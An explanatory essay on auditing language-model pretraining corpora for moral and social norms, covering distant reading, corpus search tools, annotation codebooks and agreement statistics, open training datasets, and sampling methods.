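# Auditing pretraining corpora for moral and social norms

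## What a norm audit is and what it is meant to show

A norm audit measures which moral and social norms a body of text expresses, how often they occur, and how far the writers approve of them. Here the text is a language model's pretraining corpus, the web pages, books, forum threads and papers from which the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The corpus usually contains trillions of tokens. Most of the writers had purposes other than describing norms, such as sharing a recipe, reporting a court case or complaining about a landlord, but they also recorded what they expected of men and women, whom they thought people should obey, and what they considered wrong.

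Literary historians and computational social scientists have measured the moral and social views expressed in old books for about two decades. Their methods could describe the norms in a pretraining corpus, which is useful in itself to anyone deciding what to include. They could also help predict which norms a model will express, but even an accurate description of the corpus can fail to predict them if the model's output doesn't reflect the norms in the text.

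### From corpus to assistant

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next a little more probable. Nobody labels any sentence as morally good or bad. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given in the same vein, whether that text is a sermon or a flame war.

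Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example conversations that show good answers. Many then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a math problem is solved correctly.

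The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the data and intermediate versions ("checkpoints") for every training stage of one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents, and finally post-training. The midtraining mix deliberately includes some instruction data and worked reasoning, so the line between base model and assistant is not sharp. Few developers publish this much. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models, of which only the OLMo and Apertus models came with known training data and a checkpoint for each post-training stage.

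One reason to look for a model's norms in the pretraining corpus is that it supplies nearly all of the training data. For OLMo 2, a previous-generation model with 32 billion parameters, *OLMoTrace* (2025) lists 4.6 trillion training tokens, of which 1.6 billion, or about one in 2,900, came from post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for the categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological scheme that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (some versions add liberty). It found all five in base models as separable directions in their internal activity, with authority the strongest and loyalty the weakest. Post-training reorganized this structure but did not introduce it. This is good evidence that models learn moral distinctions from ordinary text, but weaker evidence about norms, because a model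 can represent the difference between talk of loyalty and talk of purity without favouring either.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) took an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and looked up training documents that match their wording. For answers in English, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training. These figures need to be compared with each stage's share of the training documents. By the document counts in *OLMoTrace*, pretraining accounts for about 97% of all training documents and post-training for about 0.05%, so post-training documents turned up some fifty times as often as their share would predict. The corpus is a plausible source of a model's norms, but post-training is a serious alternative.

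### Distant reading

Nobody can read 4.6 trillion tokens. Literary historians have long had a smaller version of this problem. Raymond Williams remarked in 1961 that no one had read, or could have read, all the novels of the nineteenth century. In 2000, the literary scholar Franco Moretti named the usual remedy "distant reading". His *Conjectures on World Literature* argued that close reading only makes sense if very few texts matter, and that seeing past the canon requires distance, which he called "a condition of knowledge". At first, "distant reading" mostly meant synthesising other scholars' research, but it now means studying thousands of texts through computed patterns.

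The essential step is to fix a question and a sample before looking at what the sample contains, which doesn't require a computer. Janice Radway did this in *Reading the Romance* (1984), where she coded twenty romance novels for the same features and gave questionnaires to a community of women who read such books. Later computational work follows the same order. A scholar who skips this step and has 100,000 novels to quote from can support almost any thesis about the past. The problem is worse with a corpus of three billion documents, where an auditor who looks for sexist or servile passages will certainly find them.

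Distant readers have their longest record on gender roles, authority and moral change. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) drew on 104,000 books and found that mid-nineteenth-century novelists used very different language for men and for women, and that the difference has weakened steadily since. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the University of Illinois press office, the study also found that the space given to women characters shrank from 1800 to 1960. A single score for "gender norms" would have hidden the fact that fiction became less rigid about gender over the same decades in which it gave women less space.

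Studies of authority and moral change usually rely on word frequency over time. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) charted 304 moral terms in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. The terms were divided into six sets, one for general moral words such as "good" and "evil" and one for each of the five moral foundations, including authority. General moral words and words about purity fell steeply until about 1980 and then rebounded. Words about group loyalty rose throughout the century, and words about harm rose sharply after 1980. These frequencies show how often writers used each moral vocabulary, but not whether they were demanding obedience, for example, or ridiculing it. An auditor looking for norms has to find a way to tell these uses apart.

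### Counting and searching at scale

Computer scientists have also audited training corpora, mostly to address concerns other than norms. The best-known example is *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024), which extended earlier audits of single corpora, such as the 2021 audit by Jesse Dodge and colleagues of C4, a cleaned-up web crawl. Its platform uses two operations and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, which together contain more than 35 terabytes of text.

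Counting means going through the entire corpus, with the work split across many processors, and tallying some property of each document. When there are too many possible values to hold in memory, as with ten-token sequences, the program instead stores a short numerical fingerprint of each value, though two values may occasionally share a fingerprint. Searching uses an index, like the one at the back of a book, to return the documents that contain a given string and the number of times it appears.

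With these tools, Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA, were duplicates. In the Pile, whose makers repeated some sources on purpose, the figure was over 60%. Duplicates matter to a norm audit because a model can learn from the same text, such as a sermon, many times. Across the corpora, between 1% and 16.5% of documents contained toxic language according to an automatic classifier, and between 0.01% and 16.6% according to a taxonomy of toxic terms. The low ends of those ranges differ a hundredfold, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the detection method. In the largest corpus, mC4-en, they estimated that there were 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. Its most common source was google.com, with over 5% of the documents.

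Their method for checking personal data is a good model for anyone measuring something harder. For each corpus, they took 100 random matches and checked by hand how many were real. With the same kind of pattern search, 66% of the apparent phone numbers in mC4-en were real, but only 9% were in the Stack, a corpus of computer code. Since the accuracy of a phone number search can vary this much between corpora, an auditor should not assume that a detector for deference to one's elders will be any more consistent.

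Search tools have improved a good deal since. The index behind *What's in My Big Data?* takes up about twice the space of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 44% by using a compressed data structure from bioinformatics. It indexed 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. Counting a short string takes less than half a second. Like its predecessors, the system matches only exact strings. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) can search trillions of tokens for passages that match approximately, with words missing, added or replaced by others of similar meaning. *TokenSmith* (2025) combines search with inspection and editing, so a researcher can find passages and alter them before training a model.

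With such tools an auditor can retrieve every page containing the claim that a wife should obey her husband, in those or similar words. The results will include marriage manuals, as well as works by historians who quote such manuals to condemn them. The analysis in *What's in My Big Data?* that comes closest to measuring norms is a tally of how sentiment co-occurs with demographic terms. Sentiment is only a partial guide to norms, because a writer can describe women warmly and still hold that they belong at home.

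### Describing a corpus, predicting a model

Even an accurate map of the norms in a corpus does not show whether the same norms will appear in the output of a model trained on it. Training data and model output are both ordinary language, so an auditor can measure them in the same ways, a point Elazar and colleagues make in favour of studying data. This makes it possible to compare the two, but the auditor has to measure the output as well to find out whether they match.

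A recent study of gender shows that a model's behaviour can differ from what its training data would suggest. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive checkpoints of a small Olmo 3 model write 9,600 short life stories about people in fifteen occupations, from prompts that didn't state anyone's gender, and recorded which gender the model supplied. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 after DPO and 3.14 after reinforcement learning. They then checked whether the SFT data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, accounted for the change. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which they judge too small to explain the effect. Mentions of most of the fifteen occupations were predominantly male, which would have suggested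 that fine-tuning pushed the model towards men.

The case has limits. The base model needed a differently worded prompt from the others, so part of the first jump may come from the prompt. The data were also for fine-tuning, not pretraining, and a subtler measurement might have predicted the outcome better than counting words and labelling mentions. Still, the description of the data was sound as far as it went, yet using it as a forecast gave the wrong direction.

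Radway's study of romance readers found a similar gap between what a text contains and how it affects people. The women she questioned used the novels to declare independence from their duties as wives and mothers, even though the plots had traditional gender roles. A critic looking only at the plots could easily have concluded that the books taught women to accept those roles. Language models are very different from human readers, but that doesn't make it any safer to infer a text's effect from its content.

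Training data attribution works in the opposite direction, from something the model did back to the training documents that contributed to it. The more mathematical versions give every document an influence score. *OLMoTrace*, a simple related method, highlights spans of a model's answer that also occur in the training data and shows the documents they occur in. This establishes that the wording matches, not that those documents caused the answer. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) tested whether the foods and clothes that OLMo-7B named for each of 110 cultures were memorised associations from its corpus. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the corpus and none for some rare ones, and it tended to name very common items whatever the culture. An attribution study of this kind needs a behaviour to start from, so it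 cannot warn of one that nobody has thought to test, whereas a norm audit could.

### How close existing work comes

As of December 2026 there appears to be no published audit that applies the methods historians use to study gender roles, authority and moral change to a whole pretraining corpus. Literary scholars have mostly used language models as instruments for their own research instead. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), describes distant reading in the age of language models as a way to follow sentiment or relationships between characters across entire novels. But in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) urge AI researchers to consider the "conceptual and cultural characteristics" of pretraining data as well as its effect on performance.

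*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest existing work in method to a norm audit. It examines passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, for features that narratologists study in novels, including whether events are told from someone's perspective, how central conflict is, and how specific the time and place are. The researchers annotated 400 passages by hand, had a language model label 25,000 more, trained small classifiers that need little compute on those labels, and ran them over about 13 million passages. The same steps would work for auditing norms.

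One of their results is a reason to doubt that a corpus's norms can be inferred from its list of sources. Within a single source, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, narrative features varied on average almost as much as in the whole sample (a standard deviation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that knowing the source does not reduce the variation at all). Sorting by topic or format reduced it only slightly. Norms may be more closely tied to their sources than narrative features are, but nobody has shown this.

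Johnson and colleagues measured how stories work, not what they present as good. Their sample deliberately over-represents narrative, so it cannot be used to estimate how common any feature is in Dolma itself, and they did not test for a link to model behavior. The nearest work on norms concerns politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of training documents by their stance on eight policy issues and compared the results with the models' stances.

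## Deciding what counts as a norm in a text

Before counting anything, an auditor has to turn a claim about a corpus into a question about individual passages that two people working separately would usually answer the same way. The claim that a corpus teaches deference to fathers, for example, can't be checked as it stands. "Teaches" refers to an effect on a model, which only testing the model could establish, and "deference" could mean anything from asking for advice to accepting an arranged marriage.

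### Wording the norm

An auditor can ask annotators which norms they find in some material. *VideoNorms* (2025), a dataset of norms in video clips, tried this in a pilot and found it highly ineffective. Each clip had many candidate norms, so the annotators disagreed, and the work was slow and tiring. *VideoNorms* instead had a model propose norms and asked people to judge whether each one was correct, accepting that this would miss some norms. Similarly, an auditor who fixes the list of norms in advance gets labels that can be compared, but learns nothing about norms that aren't on the list.

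Each norm needs careful wording. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) includes instructions for a language model inferring the norm behind a story with two contrasting actions. The model must not just restate an action or use a maxim such as "be good". It must keep the behaviour, the people affected and any relevant conditions, and add no cultural assumptions that the story doesn't support. By that standard, "respect your elders" is too vague for an audit, and "Tomas should have sold the boat when his father told him to" is too specific. "A grown son should do what his father tells him" is about right. The word "grown" excludes the ordinary rules for small children that are common on parenting websites.

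Some norms are hard to put into words. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) separates explicit norms, such as laws, which a community can state exactly in shared language, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A codebook (the written instructions that annotators follow) works best for explicit norms. Annotators who use one will probably miss many implicit norms, even in novels full of scenes where people follow them.

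### Five ways a text can carry a norm

The invented sentence "A grown son does what his father tells him" could be an anthropologist's observation or a preacher's order. Small changes make clear which is meant.

| What the writer does | Example | Stance towards the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a regularity | In this valley, grown sons usually do what their fathers tell them. | Neutral |
| Reports that others hold the norm | People in this valley believe that a grown son should do what his father tells him. | Neutral |
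| Depicts a breach | Tomas, who was thirty, did not do what his father told him. | Depends on the rest of the scene |
| Prescribes | A grown son should do what his father tells him. | Supports |
| Condemns | It was shameful of Tomas not to do what his father told him. | Supports |
| Condemns | It is shameful to expect a grown son to do what his father tells him. | Opposes |

A regularity in behavior is a norm only if someone thinks people ought to follow it. The sons in the valley may obey just because their fathers own the land. Reports need their own label because historians and journalists often describe norms they don't share. Condemnation has two rows because a writer can condemn either the disobedient son or the rule he broke, and "condemns" alone doesn't show whether the writer supports the rule.

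Breaches are the hardest to label because whether a text supports the norm depends heavily on what happens after someone breaks it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested models on short stories in which a character either keeps a norm, with or without praise from bystanders, or breaks it, with or without a sanction. The sanction may be as mild as a bystander's gentle advice. A scene probably supports the norm if the whole village stops speaking to a character who breaks it, and probably undermines the norm if he leaves, prospers and never regrets it.

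Stories can also convey a norm without anyone stating it. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) uses a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one to train classifiers that identify whether an action is socially acceptable and which principle it follows or violates. The table above has no row for a scene in which a son obeys. The simplest solution is to count it as a description, unless someone in the story praises him.

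Keeping these labels separate also helps predict a model's behaviour, because in training experiments asserted norms have shifted models more than described scenes have.

### Moral foundations

An auditor could borrow existing categories instead of writing a list of norms. The most common choice is moral foundations theory. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gave their annotators a short definition of each foundation, naming both its virtue and its vice:

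- Care/harm: preventing or inflicting pain or suffering.
- Fairness/cheating: equity, justice and rights.
- Loyalty/betrayal: obligations to a group, family or nation.
- Authority/subversion: deference to tradition or legitimate authority. Their example is that it's rude to walk away from your boss mid-conversation.
- Sanctity/degradation: purity, and disgust at certain things or actions.

These categories describe the kind of moral concern in a passage, so they can be used to compare very different texts. But they are too coarse for the question about fathers. Obedience to a father could fall under authority, loyalty or both, and so could obedience to a general. Because each label covers both a virtue and its vice, a sermon on obeying one's parents and an essay urging sons to defy tyrannical fathers could both be labeled authority/subversion.

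The labels are also hard to apply consistently. *MFTCXplain* (2025) had two language models, both now outdated, find moral foundations in tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of up to three human labels. Even with this lenient scoring, the models' F1 score (from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms) rarely passed 0.35. It often passed 0.7 when they judged whether the same tweets were hate speech. Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty probably comes from the categories.

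### Rules of thumb

Forbes and colleagues also developed a more specific unit, the "rule of thumb", which joins a judgment to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." They showed crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of everyday stories. The workers wrote 292,000 rules that these situations brought to mind, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Rules written for the same situation often support different judgments of it. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", they include that injuring people is unacceptable and that it's OK to want revenge. Workers then labelled the rules on twelve attributes, such as moral foundation, legality, cultural pressure and how many people would agree.

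When workers recorded how good or bad an action was, they had to transcribe the judgment in the rule, not give their own. They could note elsewhere that few people would agree with it. An auditor should copy this instruction unchanged, so that an annotator who finds paternal authority absurd can still accurately label a sermon that endorses it.

The main drawback for an audit is that the workers thought up the rules themselves. Someone who reads that Tomas ignored his father may think of a rule about respect or one about independence, and both would be valid. A tally of such rules reflects the 137 workers as much as the text. Of the workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

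Even among such similar people, labels for one of the twelve attributes, the share of the public that would accept a rule, were close to useless. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on this attribute for 400 rules, each labelled by fifty people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was -0.032. Eleven language models agreed with each other slightly more, but their highest alpha was only 0.155. Annotators therefore shouldn't have to guess how widely society holds a norm. They can label what the writer of a passage is doing, and the auditor can count the labels.

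For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction. They gave workers a behaviour and a setting, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a cafe is fine for a customer but not for a barista on shift. The resulting 155,000 norms have an average of 2.6 conditions each, such as a person's role or age, the time of day or the country. Adding a condition can reverse a norm. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. Deference to fathers surely has exceptions too, such as when the father is drunk or the son is king, and a rule of thumb easily leaves them out.

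*NormBank* is weaker at separating description from prescription. Its label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people think very likely, so "sons usually obey" and "sons must obey" would get the same label. Ziems and colleagues chose this because they wanted to record observable social life, not moral verdicts. They considered agreement between annotators a poor measure of quality for such a creative task, so they asked outside evaluators to check a sample. The evaluators judged only 55% of the entries fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One annotator, who probably knew of a Cambodian New Year custom, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day, while another marked it as unexpected.

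### Moral words and moral demands

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what an audit needs, because its annotators labelled what writers were doing in existing texts. It defines a moralization as an argument that invokes a moral value to justify a demand. Annotators marked the value (sorted by moral foundation), the demand, and the protagonists, meaning whoever makes the demand, has to meet it, or would gain or lose by it. Nearly half of the demands (47%) were implicit. One writer complained that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality, and the annotators spelled out the demand as "Women should be paid equally."

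The corpus has 11,503 German passages, most about five sentences long, and each contains at least one word from a list of 3,000 that often signal morality. Only 21% of the passages are moralizations. For example, a passage accusing a mayor of ignoring child poverty while funding prestige projects is a moralization, but a passage about researchers who collected data on child poverty is not, even though the moral vocabulary is the same. This is a serious problem for methods that only count moral words, as moral dictionaries do.

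The share of moralizations varied widely by genre. It was 36% in parliamentary debates, 34% in newspaper commentaries, 32% in interviews and 28% in letters to the editor, but only 12% in court reports, 7% in Wikipedia discussions and 5% in non-fiction books. Counting moral words would therefore overstate moralizing far more in non-fiction books than in parliamentary debates.

Two annotators who judged whether passages were moralizations reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of passages on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each says yes to a fifth of the passages, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8²), and a kappa of 0.71 means that they agree on about 91%. Correcting for chance matters even more for rare norms. Two annotators who each find the norm about fathers in 1% of passages would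 agree on 98% of them even if they labelled at random.

A good kappa doesn't show how common something is, however. When five members of the project labelled the same 150 passages, two student assistants with a few months' experience found moralizations in 23–24% of them, while three more experienced researchers averaged 38%. Language models averaged 59%. Becker and colleagues suggest that people detect more as they become familiar with the definition, which is broader than the everyday idea of moralizing. It's also possible that people who work with a concept for years begin to see it too readily. Either way, the choice of annotators could change an estimate of prevalence by more than half. Rechecking had a similar effect. After three experts rechecked the test-set passages first labelled neutral, 45% of the test set counted as moralizations, compared with 18% of the rest of the corpus.

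This definition is also too narrow for a norm audit. "Do what your father tells you" plainly states a norm, but it isn't a moralization because it gives no moral reason for the demand. The auditor should keep requiring a demand and protagonists but make the value optional.

### The objection from the humanities

Many humanities scholars would doubt that any codebook can settle what counts as a norm in a text. Klein and colleagues argue that people make meaning when they read, and that it is "impossible to map consistently". They cite Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention. Their example of careful reading is *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. A scholar of these poems has to know a historical Jamaican dialect, Caribbean history, American literature and Black studies. An annotator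 with five sentences and half a minute is much less able to work out what a text means.

Irony makes norms even harder to identify. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with the claim that everyone acknowledges a rich single man must want a wife. Taken literally, this is a report of a shared belief, but Jane Austen is making fun of the people who hold it. Genre can change a sentence's meaning just as much. "A grown son does what his father tells him" states a rule in a legal code, but in a comedy the audience may be waiting for the son to do the opposite.

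Fixed categories can also impose one culture's scheme on another culture's texts. *MFTCXplain* lists the normative assumptions of moral foundations theory as a source of bias in its data. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the rule-of-thumb format around China's twelve core socialist values, which they expanded into fifty narrower ones. After removing near-duplicates and rules that didn't fit, they kept only 32,059 of the 292,000 rules in *Social Chemistry 101*. On topics such as surrogacy, firearms and drugs, they found rules in the older collections that conflicted with their own.

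The reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.85, but part of their task was to check whether each rule fitted the official framework. High agreement shows that people can apply a scheme consistently, but the scheme may still not suit the texts.

Every account of the norms in a corpus relies on somebody's categories, and a codebook at least puts them in writing. A critic can then point to a rule, produce a passage it handles badly, and ask for a revision. Becker and colleagues revised their manual in this way after six annotators had tried it on 200 moralizations. Klein and colleagues advise researchers to accept that annotations always encode a perspective, and to document it. The documentation should include disagreements between annotators, which are hidden when an auditor publishes only the majority label. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) argues that when people label morally ambiguous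 material differently, they may be showing real differences in moral outlook rather than making mistakes.

This reply addresses hidden assumptions better than missing context. No revision will help an annotator recognise a parody from five sentences, so the codebook has to provide more of the surrounding text and a "can't tell" option.

### A sample codebook entry

The entry below covers a single norm. Its threshold for agreement is a judgment call, set near the level Becker and colleagues reached.

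| Field | Instruction to annotators |
|---|---|
| Norm | A grown son should do what his father tells him. |
| Include | Orders, wishes or permission from a father to a son who is clearly an adult. |
| Exclude | Sons under 18; God as father; affection or gratitude without obedience. Daughters have a separate entry, so that the auditor can compare the two. |
| Context | Read the marked passage, the paragraphs before and after it, and the name of the source. |
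| What the writer does | Choose one: describes, reports, depicts a breach, prescribes, condemns, none of these. If several apply, choose the one that shows the writer's own view most directly. |
| If a breach | Note whether anyone in the text punishes the son, praises him, or does neither. |
| If condemnation | Note whether the writer condemns the son's conduct or the norm itself. |
| Quotations | Label the quoted speaker separately. Treat the writer as reporting unless the writer clearly agrees or disagrees. |
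| Stance | Supports, opposes, neutral or cannot tell. Give the writer's stance, not your own. |
| Conditions | Copy any stated exception, such as "unless his father is drunk". |
| Irony | If the context makes the irony clear, label the intended stance. If not, choose "cannot tell". |
| Counts | "At forty he still asked his father's leave to travel, as a son should." (prescribes, supports) |
| Does not count | "At forty he still wrote to his father every week." (affection, no obedience) |
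| Agreement check | Two people label the same 200 passages separately, half of them from a targeted search so that the norm occurs often enough. If kappa for any field is below 0.7, rewrite the instruction and test it on new passages. |
| Record | Keep every annotator's labels, a short note on who wrote the entry and from what background, and a dated list of changes. |

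## Getting access to the corpus and drawing a sample

An auditor with a tested codebook still needs passages to apply it to, and for most language models only the developer has them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight, and Claude and GPT are neither. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, which found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

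### Models with open training data

A few groups, mostly non-profit or publicly funded, do release their data. These are the main options as of December 2026.

| Model | Training data | What an auditor should know |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Dolma 3, 5.9 trillion tokens | Mostly web pages, plus text from PDFs; post-training data is also public |
| Pythia | The Pile | Released in 2023; copyrighted portions are unavailable |
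| Falcon2-11B | RefinedWeb | Web pages only |
| SmolLM3, Marin, Apertus | Mixtures of public datasets | Share some datasets with OLMo 3 |
| Prelude 9B | About 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages | Data for the last training phase is still to come |

The newest is Prelude, from a consortium that the European Union co-funds. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, 80% of the model's data is English text, mathematics and code, and the remaining 20% is in other languages. Ettinger and colleagues also list Gaperon and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open. Olmicro, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, is an option for experiments on a small budget. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

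Copyright limits access to parts of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) could analyse only its non-copyrighted portions. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues report that the Pile's book collection seems to come from a torrent of copyrighted e-books and includes many romances, mysteries and children's books. Anyone auditing the corpus for gender norms would especially want to read those.

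Open corpora also overlap. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and two large ones with Apertus. An auditor who finds the same norm in two of these corpora may have found it in the same documents. Ceron and colleagues therefore compared OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose data do not overlap.

A model may not have been trained on all of its published corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained the smaller OLMo 3 model on the full mix but stopped training the larger one at 5.5 trillion tokens, which left out about 7% of the mix.

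### When the data is closed

The usual substitute is a proxy, an open corpus that resembles what the developer probably used. *Dolma* (2024) presents its corpus, the predecessor of Dolma 3, partly as a response to the lack of access to commercial models' pretraining data. How well a proxy works depends on what the auditor is measuring. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all three of the unrelated pretraining corpora they studied, with left-to-right ratios of 1.77 in Dolma 3, 2.27 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 in the Pile. A proxy would have shown the direction of the imbalance and its rough size. But Deas and colleagues found African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 0.007% of documents in one general-purpose corpus and 0.18% in another. For something that rare, a proxy could be wrong by a factor of about 25.

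An auditor can improve a proxy by matching its proportions to those of the closed corpus. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that estimates these proportions from a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols, so the order of the merges depends on the text the developer trained the tokenizer on. The order can indicate how much of that text was code or German, but not how the text portrayed fathers.

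Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual documents. Prelude's model card includes such a summary, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), an article in the German trade press. An auditor of a closed model could use the list of domains to build a closer proxy for its corpus. But an auditor would learn little about norms from the list alone if norms vary within a source as much as Johnson and colleagues found that narrative features do.

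Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a model was trained on a particular book. With an open corpus, a text search will usually answer this. With a closed model, the auditor can choose passages from the book where nothing else gives away a character's name, blank out the name, and ask the model to fill it in. If the model succeeds far more often than it does with similar books published after its training ended, it was probably trained on the text. If the developer reveals token probabilities, the auditor can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the book's exact wording than to close paraphrases.

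Both tests can give wrong results. A model may have learned a famous passage from reviews and study guides without training on the book, or it may have trained on an obscure book once and retained almost none of its wording. Even a reliable test would only show that a book was present, not how common its norms are in the rest of the corpus.

### Drawing a uniform sample

With an open corpus, the auditor can usually label only a sample. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection and takes a single pass through the corpus. To draw N documents, the program keeps the first N it reads. After that, it keeps the i-th document with probability N/i, replacing a randomly chosen document from those it already holds.

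To see why this is fair, suppose that after i documents each has a probability N/i of being in the sample. The next document enters with probability N/(i+1). A document already in the sample is replaced with probability N/(i+1) × 1/N = 1/(i+1), so it stays with probability i/(i+1). Each earlier document is therefore in the sample with probability N/i × i/(i+1) = N/(i+1), the same as the new document.

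Ceron and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out the code and mathematics subsets and later removed non-English documents, which left 473,837 from Dolma 3. Their percentages therefore describe English documents outside those subsets. An auditor should report such exclusions, because a norm will look rarer if the total includes millions of code files.

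Picking a few of the files ("shards") that make up a corpus and reading those in full is quicker, but it can be much less precise. Deas and colleagues sampled shards from their four largest corpora. Their sample from one of these, RedPajama-v2, contained 176 million documents, yet their estimate of 0.18% had a 99% interval of plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. If that many documents had been drawn independently, the margin would have been about 0.001 points. The margin was probably wider because the shards differed a lot from each other, which made the effective sample size closer to the number of shards.

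### Sampling by topic and format

A uniform sample contains few documents of the rarer kinds, so an auditor who wants to compare kinds needs to sort the documents first. The most useful scheme for this at present is WebOrganizer, by Wettig and colleagues. It assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, for a total of 576 bins.

| | Categories |
|---|---|
| Topics | Adult; Art & Design; Crime & Law; Education & Jobs; Entertainment; Fashion & Beauty; Finance & Business; Food & Dining; Games; Hardware; Health; History; Home & Hobbies; Industrial; Literature; Politics; Religion; Science & Technology; Social Life; Software; Software Development; Sports & Fitness; Transportation; Travel |
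| Formats | About (Organization); About (Personal); Academic Writing; Audio Transcript; Comment Section; Content Listing; Creative Writing; Customer Support; Documentation; FAQ; Knowledge Article; Legal Notices; Listicle; News Article; News (Organization); Nonfiction Writing; Personal Blog; Product Page; Q&A Forum; Spam / Ads; Structured Data; Truncated; Tutorial; User Review |

Wettig and colleagues started from existing web directories, had a large language model sort sample pages, and revised the categories where the model had difficulty. They then trained two small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one. Topic and format were nearly independent (normalized mutual information was about 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means each determines the other). When the researchers let an algorithm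 group similar pages automatically, the groups matched topic much more closely than format. Such groups would be less useful for a norm audit, because they could put a sermon together with a church's privacy policy if the two share a topic.

The scheme gives each page only one topic and one format, so a blog post about both religion and marriage has to go under one or the other. It also was not built for code, mathematics or reference works. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used the bins to trace a model's abilities to parts of its corpus, and the scheme could be applied to about 87% of the distinct documents in Dolma 3.

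The bins differ greatly in size. Matlin and colleagues counted 44 million documents of academic writing on science and technology, but only 436 of technical documentation on social life. They sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or every document if the bin held fewer. A proportional sample of the same total size would have included fewer than 10,000 documents from 426 of the 576 bins.

Equal sampling is good for comparing bins, but an unweighted average over the sample is not a reliable estimate of a norm's rate in the corpus. Suppose (these rates are invented) that a norm appears in 4% of customer support pages on religion and 0.4% of creative writing on literature. An auditor who reads 10,000 of each would find it in about 440 of 20,000 documents, or 2.2%. But the corpus has about 37,000 of the customer support pages and 10.7 million of the creative writing documents, so the combined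 rate is about 0.41%.

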